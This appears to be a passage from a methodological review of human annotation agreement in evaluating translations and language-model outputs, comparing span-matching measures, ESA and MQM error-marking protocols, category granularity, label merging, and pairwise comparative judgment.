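Exact match requires the two spans to be identical, so P and Q score 0. Under any overlap, one shared character is enough, so they score 1. Character F1 counts characters rather than spans. P marked 4 characters and Q marked 16, and they share 4, so they score 2 × 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.40. A researcher can also convert the marks to sentence labels. P and Q both found fault only with sentence 2, so they agree on all four sentence labels.

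| Measure | P ("1896") and Q ("in November 1896") | P ("1896") and R ("November") |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-overlap F1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement on sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw agreement on all 238 characters | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Alpha on all 238 characters | 0.38 | −0.02 |

P and Q agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Exact match gives them the same score as P and R, who marked different errors, one of which isn't real. Sentence labels overstate agreement, because they count P and R as agreeing fully even though each thinks the span the other marked is correct. Raw agreement on characters is useless here because the annotators left most of the text unmarked. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of court cases with personal details marked for removal, includes a similar warning that character-level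 scores are somewhat optimistic because unmarked characters count as agreement.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks with those of professional translators, using a threshold that required the overlap to be at least 80% of the shorter span. P and Q pass that test because Q's span contains all of P's, but so would P and someone who highlighted the whole answer. The choice of measure affected the order of two models. xCOMET-XXL, a specialised translation metric, beat the language model Mistral-Large by 0.28 to 0.23 under the threshold rule, but lost by 0.26 to 0.28 on character F1. The second gap is well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the two are about equally close to the human marks.

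Krippendorff's unitized alpha adapts his coefficient to free spans. It treats the text as a continuous line, compares the stretches where different annotators' spans intersect, and corrects for chance. The alpha in the table is a simplified version that treats each character as a separate yes/no item. Because such measures work with lengths, long spans count for more than short ones. In an example from Mathet (2017), *The Agreement Measure γcat*, two annotators both mark "Barack Hussein Obama II" and, later, "Obama". They agree on the category of the first name but not the second, so they agree on half the names, but agreement is 80% if each word counts equally.

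The gamma measure, which Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015) introduced in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, treats each span as a whole. It first pairs the spans that annotators most likely meant to mark the same thing, leaving some unpaired. It then scores each pair on how far apart the boundaries are and how much the categories differ, and averages these scores into a number called disorder. Next it shuffles the annotations many times to find how much disorder chance would produce. Gamma is 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder), so 1 means identical annotations. In error marking, annotators are often right to mark nothing in a good output, but gamma is undefined if either of them does so. Kasner and colleagues note this drawback, and had to skip those texts and score them separately.

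A researcher can't tell from a single gamma value whether low agreement comes from boundaries or categories. Mathet therefore designed a companion measure, gamma-cat, which keeps the pairing step but then scores only categories. Measures based on intersections can't separate boundary and category disagreement so cleanly. When two annotators mark the same three adjacent units with the same categories but slightly different edges, one annotator's first unit overlaps the other's second. In Mathet's example, these measures then count about 20% of the overlapping length as category disagreement, even though the annotators chose the same categories.

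Comparing a strict measure with a lenient one is a simpler way to find boundary disagreements. In *CuRIAM* (2023), annotators marked passages about language in opinions of the US Supreme Court. F1 for definitions and for two types of cited source rose sharply, to at least 0.8, when any overlap with the same category counted as a match. The annotators had found the same passages but marked different boundaries. F1 hardly rose for short, frequent cue words, partly because annotators had missed many of them.

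These scores are hard to compare between studies. A "partial" match in *CuRIAM* is any overlap within the same category, whereas in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* it means two spans start at the same character. James reports that F1, gamma and similar measures have no standard scale, and recommends relative comparisons instead.

### Marking errors with and without categories

Machine translation is a good place to test this view because two of its annotation protocols differ mainly in whether annotators name the type of error. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A formula deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark error spans and their severity without categories, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. If choosing a category creates disagreement,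 ESA labels should be more consistent than MQM labels.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested both ESA and MQM on English texts from the 2023 evaluation campaign of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each text had 13 German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Three separate groups labelled the translations. Eight bilingual speakers used ESA, ten translators from another supplier also used ESA, and ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. Two months later, annotators repeated their work under both protocols.

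| | Same annotator twice: ESA | Same annotator twice: MQM | Different annotators: ESA | Different annotators: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation of scores | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Also marked an error in the segment | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| The same, for minor errors | 70.7% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 44.4% |
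| The same, for major errors | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 62.9% |

The Kendall correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the segments, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the scores is to a straight line. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA has the higher value throughout, but in their own results the Kendall correlation was higher for MQM when the same people repeated the task.

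The comparison between different annotators, in which ESA appears clearly better, is unfair to MQM. The two ESA groups worked with the same interface, but for MQM the researchers compared their own group with the annotators of the original WMT campaign, who had used other software and seen the translations in a different order. The WMT annotators also marked 3.37 errors per segment, compared with 0.53 for the new group. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were not equivalent and attribute most of the difference in error counts to the annotators themselves.

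Later evidence supports that explanation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* by Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), evaluators more qualified than those in the 2024 WMT campaign repeated its ESA labelling of English-to-Russian translations in a nearly identical set-up. They marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 by the original annotators. If changing the annotators can multiply the error count by five without changing the protocol, the low agreement between two MQM campaigns is weak evidence against categories.

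The repeat labelling gives a fairer comparison because it compares each annotator's labels with their own earlier ones under the same conditions, although the ESA and MQM groups still consisted of different people. ESA does better on the Pearson correlation and on finding errors in the same segments, MQM does better on rank order, and the two are practically equal on major errors. The Pearson figure may favour ESA for reasons unrelated to categories. MQM deductions have no limit, while ESA scores can't go below 0, so a few long segments with many errors can dominate the MQM correlation.

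The ESA figures are also odd because, on both correlations, two different groups agreed with each other more than annotators agreed with their own earlier work. One would normally expect the reverse, since the same person brings the same standards both times. Kocmi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these values, and differences of this size may be partly chance.

The two correlations also don't isolate the effect of removing the category decision, because ESA and MQM differ in how they produce scores as well as in whether annotators assign error categories. An ESA score is the annotator's own holistic judgment, made after marking the errors, whereas an MQM score is a sum of fine-grained labels, calculated with the formula.

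ESA has nevertheless become a standard protocol. Popov and colleagues describe ESA and MQM as the dominant approaches, and the human evaluation data from WMT's 2025 campaign include ESA labels for 14 language pairs. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the saving mainly to the lack of categories, which take time to choose and, according to Kocmi and colleagues, require experts. The variant in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows annotators several translations of a document at once and describes each score range in more detail, with steps of five points. It still has two severities and no categories. The 2026 WMT campaign appears to have used contrastive evaluation too, since *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, lists a forthcoming report on the campaign subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

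### What happens as more has to match

Kocmi and colleagues also measured agreement on spans, counting two spans as a match if they shared at least one character. The figures in their table must be for MQM, although the heading refers to ESA. The table has rows for categories, which ESA annotators never assign, and the accompanying text describes MQM annotators.

| What has to match | Same annotator twice | Different annotators |
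|---|---|---|
| Overlap only | 29.3% | 50.2% |
| Overlap and severity | 16.9% | 23.7% |
| Overlap and category | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| Overlap, severity and category | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Overlap, severity and subcategory | 8.4% | Not reported |

Agreement between different annotators falls from 50.2% when errors only have to overlap to 10.0% when severity and category must also match. When the same annotator repeats the work, it falls from 29.3% to 11.6%, or to 8.4% if the subcategory must match too. Different annotators therefore gave the same severity and category to about a fifth of the overlapping errors, and annotators repeating their own work did so for about two fifths.

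The losses multiply roughly as expected from the opening argument. Different annotators matched on severity for 47% of overlapping errors and on category for 48%. If the two decisions were unrelated, both would match for about 23% of those errors, or 11.4% of all errors. The actual figure was 10.0%. For repeated work, the same calculation gives 10.9%, and the actual figure was 11.6%.

Agreement on severity was especially poor. In both MQM campaigns, about two thirds of errors were minor, so two people who assigned severities at random in those proportions would match 56% of the time. Different annotators matched each other 47% of the time, and the same annotators matched their own earlier labels 58% of the time. Neither figure is clearly better than chance, although the proportions for the overlapping errors may differ from those for all errors. Severity is the only part of the label that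 enters the MQM score in this study, so disagreement about it directly affects the ranking of systems.

These results support the view on categories and severities but count against it on boundaries. Two spans matched if they shared even one character, so a difference in where a span begins couldn't have lowered the 29.3%. In about 70% of cases, people who looked at the same translation again two months later marked no part of the passage they had marked before. They had either changed their minds about whether it contained an error or missed the error one of the two times.

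Overlap between the two campaigns was higher, at 50.2%, mainly because the WMT annotators marked much more of the text, which makes spans more likely to overlap by chance. The direction of a comparison matters for the same reason. The WMT marks covered 93% of the spans from one ESA group, but that group's spans covered only 29% of the WMT marks. (Segments with nothing to cover count as 100%.) Quoting only the first figure would give a very misleading picture of agreement.

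*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement by comparing three independent rounds of human MQM labels from the 2023 WMT campaign, for English to German and Chinese to English translations. F1 was 0.51 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.43 when overlap was measured in characters. Differences over boundaries thus lowered F1 by only 0.08, compared with the gap of 0.49 between the any-overlap score and perfect agreement. The any-overlap score also ignored category and severity, so disagreement about those does not explain the gap.

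Requiring the same label lowered F1 further, to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. By category, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording and zero for register (a level of formality that doesn't suit the context). Some of the low values are for rare categories, where a few errors determine the result, but awkward wording was the second most common category. Annotators also seldom agreed that a segment had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that people often disagree about whether a slight imperfection is an error in a nearly perfect translation several paragraphs long.

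Boundaries might cause more trouble in other tasks. Kocmi and colleagues told their annotators that highlighting the rough area of an error was sufficient, so exact-match scoring would have penalised people for following instructions. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where people marked whatever they liked or disliked, agreement on spans was negligible. A pleasant tone has no obvious starting point, whereas most annotators marking a false date will at least include the date itself.

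### Broad and narrow category schemes

If extra decisions cause disagreement, a scheme with many narrow categories should produce more of it than one with a few broad ones. Popov and colleagues make this complaint about MQM. The core version has 8 categories and 36 subcategories, and the full version has around 200. Some overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", so even a careful annotator has to choose between them arbitrarily. For their own protocol, they cut the list to ten named error types and "Other".

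In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on both broad and narrow labels. Three annotators read 355 tweets that earlier researchers had classed as propaganda. For each tweet, they chose one of three broad groups (emotional appeals, distortion, or manipulation of trust and authority) and then the most important of 14 narrower techniques.

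| | Three broad groups | 14 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three annotators agreed | 88.5% | 47.6% |
| All three agreed | 27.9% | 7.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The raw percentages exaggerate the benefit of broad groups. With three equally likely options, at least two of three people will agree by chance 78% of the time, compared with 20% for 14 options. Alpha corrects for this and shows a much smaller advantage for the broad groups. Agreement was very poor at both levels. Most of the disagreement therefore began with the choice of broad group, before people had to distinguish between similar techniques.

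Annotators agreed on the technique more often when they had chosen the same broad group. When all three chose the same group, all three named the same technique 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% overall, and at least two named the same technique 74.7% of the time. Part of this increase is automatic, because each technique belongs to one group and annotators who name the same technique have therefore chosen the same group. But with about five techniques per group, three people choosing at random within a group would all agree only about 4% of the time, so the narrower labels did contain some shared information, though it was far from reliable.

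The study also shows that narrow categories and small units of text are separate choices. Annotators had to pick one technique for a whole tweet, although many tweets used several, so they also had to judge which was most prominent. When Sahitaj and colleagues had a language model mark propaganda spans in the larger collection, it found at least two in 93% of the tweets where it found any. Letting annotators label each span separately would remove the judgment about prominence, so a finer unit might reduce disagreement about categories, the opposite of what the view predicts.

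Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, instead used a larger unit. They had 24 students label evaluative language in TED talks sentence by sentence, because annotators had struggled to decide where an evaluative expression begins and ends. Pairs of students agreed moderately on whether a sentence was evaluative, with a kappa above 0.5 in four of eleven subject areas. Agreement on the type of evaluation (emotion, moral judgment or appreciation of a thing) was much lower, with alphas between roughly −0.04 and 0.54 depending on the type and subject.

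Two students each gave a single label to a sentence from a talk. The sentence mentioned biologists getting furious and then stressed that there was absolutely no evidence yet for life beyond Earth. One student labelled the emotion in the first clause and the other labelled the assessment in the second, so each may have been right about a different part of the sentence. If they had marked spans, a researcher could have seen that they were looking at different words. With one label per sentence, the difference appeared as a disagreement about the category. Coarser labels can therefore move disagreement too, in this case from boundaries to categories.

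Results with very narrow categories are worse still. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, sorted questions by complexity, type of answer and choice of words, with up to eight categories for each. The questions test systems that look up documents before answering. Two annotators checked the categories of 60 questions and reached 28.6% agreement, counting a match on either the exact category or its broader parent. The paper compares this with 12.5%, the chance of an exact match among eight categories. But each parent covers two categories, so annotators using all eight equally often would match on the parent by chance 25% of the time. With only 60 questions, 28.6% can't be distinguished from guessing.

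Narrow categories can still be useful if they separate cases on which systems perform differently. Fensore and colleagues measured this as the spread of average answer quality across categories. For complexity, the spread rose from 0.007 with two categories to 0.035 with four and 0.053 with eight. For answer type and word choice, it peaked at four categories and then fell. The results come from a single system, and the categories came from the program that generated the questions rather than from people, so the study tested whether the distinctions are useful but not whether annotators can draw them.

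Putting a real error in the wrong category is also less serious than marking an error that isn't there. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 spans that crowd workers had marked as errors in short texts written by language models from data such as weather forecasts. The workers had all passed a qualification test. The researchers judged 49 of the spans correct and 17 more to be real problems in the wrong category. They rejected 31. A developer who only wants to find faulty passages could use the 66 spans that marked real problems, whatever their category.

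### Merging labels afterwards

The main reply to this view is that researchers can simplify fine-grained labels after collecting them. If annotators agree that a passage is wrong but disagree on the type of error, a researcher can ignore the categories. In the MQM results of Kocmi and colleagues, this alone raises agreement between different annotators from 10.0% to at least 23.7%, and ignoring severity as well raises it to 50.2%. Wu and colleagues similarly turned their workers' inconsistent spans into yes/no labels on fixed pieces of text. Researchers who collect only an overall score can't recover an error's position or type unless someone reads the output again.

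In Popov and colleagues' protocol, annotators rated severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers then merged levels for comparison with MQM, counting 4 and 5 as major and 2 and 3 as minor. Segments averaged 1.74 major and 2.58 minor errors, which gives a penalty of 5 × 1.74 + 2.58, or 11.3 points. If level 3 counted as major instead, the penalty would be 5 × 2.99 + 1.33, or 16.3. The researcher has to choose the cut-off, but can test whether the ranking of systems depends on it. If annotators had used only major and minor labels, each would have applied their own cut-off, and researchers could not have changed it later.

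Merging doesn't always improve agreement. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) converted freely marked spans in court decisions to sentence labels. A version of F1 that gives credit for partial overlap rose for three of the labels, which suggests that some disagreement had been about boundaries. Unitized alpha, which had ranged from 0.45 for procedural history to 0.88 for background facts, hardly changed. The passages are probably long, so small differences at their edges would have little effect on a measure based on length. Merging the propaganda techniques into broad groups likewise raises alpha only from 0.12 to 0.21, because the annotators had disagreed about the groups too.

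Merging narrow categories into broad ones also works only if each narrow category is placed under the right broad one. Popov and colleagues point out that MQM places "Unjustified euphemism" under mistranslation, though it seems to belong under style. A researcher who merges subcategories into their parent categories will therefore count a complaint about tone as an error of meaning.

A merged label may also differ from what annotators would have said if asked the broad question directly. Kocmi and colleagues could check this because each ESA annotator both marked error spans and gave an overall score. They applied the MQM formula to the spans and compared both sets of scores with the original WMT labels. For the bilingual group, the Kendall correlation with the WMT labels was 0.227 for the overall scores and 0.170 for the scores calculated from spans. For the translators, the figures were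 0.250 and 0.236. Adding up the marks lost some of what the annotators noticed or weighed when they judged the whole segment. The number of major errors correlated at −0.52 with the same annotator's overall score, so it explained only about a quarter of the variation in that score.

Asking for extra detail can change which errors annotators mark, and merging can't undo that. In the repeat labelling, MQM annotators were less consistent than ESA annotators about which segments had minor errors. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the MQM annotators skipped some minor errors to save time, because each error took more work to record. But MQM annotators also marked more of the errors that the researchers had planted to test attention, so the extra work didn't make them less thorough in every way.

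Kocmi and colleagues note, however, that someone can classify ESA spans later if a developer needs to know what kinds of error a system makes. This second person would have a fixed list of marked passages, so ordinary kappa would apply, and the developer would pay for categories only where they were needed. The list would still lack any error the first annotator didn't mark.

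## The view that comparing outputs gives the steadiest judgments

An annotator who scores answers one at a time has to decide what a 4 out of 5 means and apply that standard to hundreds of answers. Standards differ between annotators, and one person's can drift during the day. Comparing two answers requires no such standard. A strict annotator and a lenient one can both prefer the same answer about the Suez Canal because its date is right, even if one would give it a 3 and the other a 5. On this view, whether annotators judge whole answers or parts of them matters less than whether they compare one with another.

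### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned this idea into a method of measurement. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same sample of handwriting seems a little better to a judge on some occasions than on others, so each sample has a typical perceived quality, S, and a spread around it, σ. When a judge compares two samples, the one that seems better at that moment wins. If they are close in quality, the worse one sometimes wins, and the share of wins shows how far apart they are:

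S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The left side is the difference in quality. On the right, x₁₂ is the share of judgments that favour sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The square root is the spread of the perceived difference between the samples, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations.

Comparing helps when r is positive. Suppose both spreads are 1 and sample 1 is better by 1 unit. If the fluctuations are unrelated, r is 0 and sample 1 wins 76% of comparisons. But r is positive if, as in Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees both samples as slightly better than usual. Comparing the samples cancels the shared part of the fluctuation, so if r is 0.5, sample 1 wins 84% of the time.

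Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a good sample makes the one beside it look worse, exaggerating the difference. He expected this contrast to be slight for complex things such as handwriting, so he thought it safe to set r at zero. If he was right, little of the error in the two judgments cancels when people compare essays or chatbot answers.

If the same annotator scores both answers separately, constant strictness also cancels out when the two scores are compared. Direct comparison is then better only if the annotator's standard drifts between the two scores, or if the scale is too coarse to record a difference the annotator can see. Direct comparison should have a much larger advantage when different people score different answers.

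Thurstone's method requires judges to compare a single quality that each item has more or less of, and they may not call two items equal. Thurstone first derived the law for one person who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group, he had to assume that the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half the annotators choose Answer B because they care most about accuracy, and the other half choose Answer A because they want an explanation, the formula gives the two answers the same quality, although no annotator thinks they are equally good.

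The method places all items on one line, so if answer A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people were often inconsistent in this way when judging complex, high-quality answers. But the researchers presented each pair in both orders and gave the two versions to different people, so the inconsistency includes disagreement between people.

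### Marking school essays

Education researchers have used the method for handwriting and children's drawings since Thurstone's time, and now use it for essays. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes a procedure in which a teacher decides which of two pieces of writing is better. Several teachers make many such choices, and a researcher fits the Bradley–Terry model to them to give each piece a score. This model is very similar to Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve to turn a difference in quality into a chance of winning. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

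The scores can be very reliable if teachers make enough comparisons. *A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) examined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 requires 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 requires 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so a set of 100 essays needs 500 to 700 judgments to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), which covers 101 datasets, concludes that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, but advises researchers to aim for a reliability of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

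These figures describe scores pooled from many judgments, so they don't show how often two teachers would agree about a given pair. They also depend on how much the essays differ. A class of children probably produces a wider range of writing than two leading language models, so the same judges would get lower reliability on the models' answers.

### How often people agree on the better output

The belief that comparisons are more consistent is common outside education too. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a study of search results, cites seven earlier works for the claim that assessors agree more when asked which of two documents is more relevant. When assessors compare AI outputs, their agreement is usually moderate at best.

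For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected the largest recent set of expert comparisons, covering 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts, from a pool of 16 people with at least a master's degree, chose the better report in each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.412 to 0.444. Agreement was higher for law (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

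The researchers deliberately made these comparisons hard by keeping only the best two reports for each question, because a model learns little from an obvious choice. Kappa would presumably have been higher for comparisons between a good report and a bad one.

A model that learns to predict these choices could exceed 71.4%, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. That figure is how often two individuals agree, whereas the model has to match the majority of three. If all pairs were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert picks the more popular report 83% of the time. A model that always picked that report would match the majority 92% of the time.

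Earlier figures from crowd workers are much weaker. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, with "equal" as a third option. One worker's choices scored 62.7% for agreement with the majority of three others, close to the roughly 60% they cite from earlier work. But they gave half a point whenever only the worker or only the majority chose "equal". If the worker chose each option about as often as the majority did, guessing would score 55%, so the chance-corrected figure is only about 0.17.

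Two other studies found agreement closer to that of the experts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), pairs of students compared chatbot replies. The table also includes the translators from the study by Song and colleagues.

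| What people compared | Annotators | Options | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies about dementia care | Caregivers and specialists | 3 | 0.52 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Research reports | Experts | 2 | 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Chatbot replies | Computer science students | 3 | 0.40 (weighted kappa) |
| Translations, English to German | Professional translators | 5, merged to 3 | 0.24 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
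| Answers from a small language model | Crowd workers | 3 | About 0.17 (estimate) |

The rows differ in annotators, texts and agreement coefficients, so their order means little. But all the values are below the 0.53 to 0.75 that Krishna et al. and Liu et al. found for yes/no labels on clauses and facts. Choosing the better of two outputs still requires people to weigh one fault against another, and seeing both outputs doesn't help them agree on how much each fault matters.

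People also change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could easily be chance, but the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their model.

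### The same translators under three protocols

A fair test of this view needs the same people to judge the same outputs with and without a comparison. Song and colleagues came close by having the same three translators judge each translation under three protocols: ordinary MQM, in which they marked errors in one translation at a time; side-by-side MQM, in which they marked errors in two translations on the same screen; and plain ranking, in which they only said which translation was better. The researchers converted every result to a three-way choice (first better, equal, second better) and calculated Krippendorff's alpha on those choices.

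| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Plain ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Errors in shared wording marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | Not applicable |
| The same, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | Not applicable |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
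| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Plain ranking is the most direct test of this view, and its agreement was only 0.02 higher than ordinary MQM's for Chinese and less than 0.01 higher for German. Translators agreed most when they compared two translations and also marked the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while plain ranking forces translators to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. If they are right, combining comparison with fine-grained labels works better than using either alone.

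The evidence for this is thin. Only the German result shows a large gain, and it rests on 104 passages. Song and colleagues write that the side-by-side protocols did not significantly increase agreement among their experts. The ordinary MQM labels also date from 2023 and the side-by-side labels from 2024, so the translators had more experience by the time they made comparisons. For Chinese, the researchers dropped the passages judged by one translator who had marked far more errors than the rest, which left 220 of 377.

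The effect on error marking is much larger. When two translations contain the same faulty words, a translator should mark them in both. Under ordinary MQM, translators did so for about a quarter of such errors in the Chinese set and under half in the German set. With both translations on the screen, the shares rose to 67.5% and 78.7%. Some of that improvement is easy to get, because a translator who marks a phrase in one translation can look for it in the other. But consistency also rose for pairs of systems that had never appeared together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese and from 45.6% to 63.5% for German. The translators may have become more alert to errors in general.

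Comparing translations side by side did not make the annotators fully consistent. Where the two translations in the Chinese set shared wording, the annotators marked nearly a third of the errors in that wording in only one translation. Some of those words may have been wrong in only one context, but in other cases the annotators probably missed an error.

Inconsistent marking also helps to explain the tie rates. A minor punctuation error carries a 0.1-point penalty in this version of MQM. If a translator marks a stray comma in one translation but misses it in the other, the scores differ and the researchers record a preference that the translator may not have. Ordinary MQM therefore produces few ties and some false preferences. Plain ranking produces some false ties, because translators can call two translations "about the same" when a closer look would have separated them. For one pair of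 German systems, 37% of judgments were ties under plain ranking, compared with 29% under side-by-side MQM and 17% under ordinary MQM.

Song and colleagues conclude that these ties limit plain ranking's ability to detect subtle differences, but in their own results plain ranking found a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each version of MQM did so in six. All three protocols picked the same winner in nine pairs, and in the tenth the difference under plain ranking was well within what chance could produce. A significant difference isn't necessarily a real difference in quality, since translators might share a preference for one system's style.

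Text length may matter more for AI outputs, which are often much longer than these passages. On the shortest third of the German passages, which averaged about 11 words, alpha was 0.31 for plain ranking and 0.19 for ordinary MQM. On the longest third, which averaged about 129 words, it was 0.16 for plain ranking and 0.23 for ordinary MQM. Each group had only about 35 passages, and there was no such reversal in the Chinese set. Still, someone comparing two long texts may plausibly forget details of one while reading the other.

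Side-by-side marking also changed which errors translators found. They marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese set than before, partly because they reclassified terminology and style errors. A review of 50 passages from one system showed that many of the accuracy errors were new. A mistranslated name, for example, can look natural until the reader sees a different name in the translation beside it.

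### Several translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA extends side-by-side marking to more than two outputs. Annotators still give each translation its own score out of 100, but with the others in view. To test the effect, *Contrastive ESA* had professional translators judge ten English-to-Japanese systems, one of them a human translator, with one to four translations per screen. Disagreement is the average difference, in points, between two scores for the same translation. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest system averages.

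| Translations per screen | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement of annotators with themselves | Range of system averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 16.5 |

Annotators disagreed least with one another when they saw three translations, which also took less time per passage than seeing one. The improvement from 20.0 to 17.0 points is larger than the margins of error. But agreement between annotators did not rise steadily with the number of translations. Annotators' agreement with themselves shows no clear trend either. It was lowest with two translations and highest with four.

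The fall in disagreement is also less impressive than it looks. When annotators saw three translations per screen instead of one, their disagreement fell by 15%, but the range of the systems' average scores also narrowed by 17%. Annotators who use less of the scale will differ by fewer points without being any better at telling systems apart. Showing more translations also hardly changed how stable the ranking was. Rankings based on part of the data had an average correlation with the full ranking of 0.80 with one translation per screen and 0.81 with three.

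A smaller experiment suggests that other changes can help about as much as comparing outputs. The researchers tested the original ESA protocol against the new one, showing annotators only one translation at a time. The new version had a more detailed, colour-coded scale, clearer guidelines and a detailed tutorial. Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, or 16%. The researchers changed the instructions, training and scale together, so it is unclear which of them helped. This test also used different annotators and only four systems, so its values should not be compared directly with the 20.0 in the table.

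Thurstone's contrast effect appeared but was small. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. The order of the translations made little difference. Random assignment spreads the effect across systems, but the effect could matter if one system always appeared beside the best one.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

If ratings and comparisons measured the same quality, the answer with the higher rating should usually win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the 500 pairs described above. One group of 13 workers rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the pairs. The researchers pooled three workers' labels for each item and converted the ratings into a winner or a tie. The results conflicted in 59.4% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show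 that this was the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that did the same tasks.)

Most of these conflicts are mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. They produced the same winner in 27.3%, and both produced a tie in 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflicts partly to people valuing different things under each method. In one example, annotators comparing two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while annotators rating the answers marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons. So the examples don't establish that either method consistently favours one quality.

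Much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons may be noise within each method. Under the half-point rule that Bansal and colleagues used for agreement between workers, the two methods have an agreement score of 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45). One worker making comparisons matched three others doing the same task with a score of 62.7%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because pooled labels should agree better than a single worker's, and there may also be some real difference between the methods. The researchers also collected ratings of both answers shown together, which conflicted with the separate ratings in 58% of cases even though both used the same scale.

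Dsouza and Kovatchev removed one source of conflict by having the same people use both methods. They had 33 students rate replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compare the same replies in pairs. Two students judged each of 720 pairs. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, the students' agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.38, nearly the same as the 0.40 for direct comparisons. Agreement on the numerical scores was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but ratings also reflect differences between replies to different requests, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

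The near-tie on preferences would be expected if comparisons help mainly by cancelling differences in how strictly people rate. Each student rated both replies in a pair, so subtracting one rating from the other already cancelled that student's strictness. The result is evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are generally more reliable, but not against using them when different people judge different outputs.

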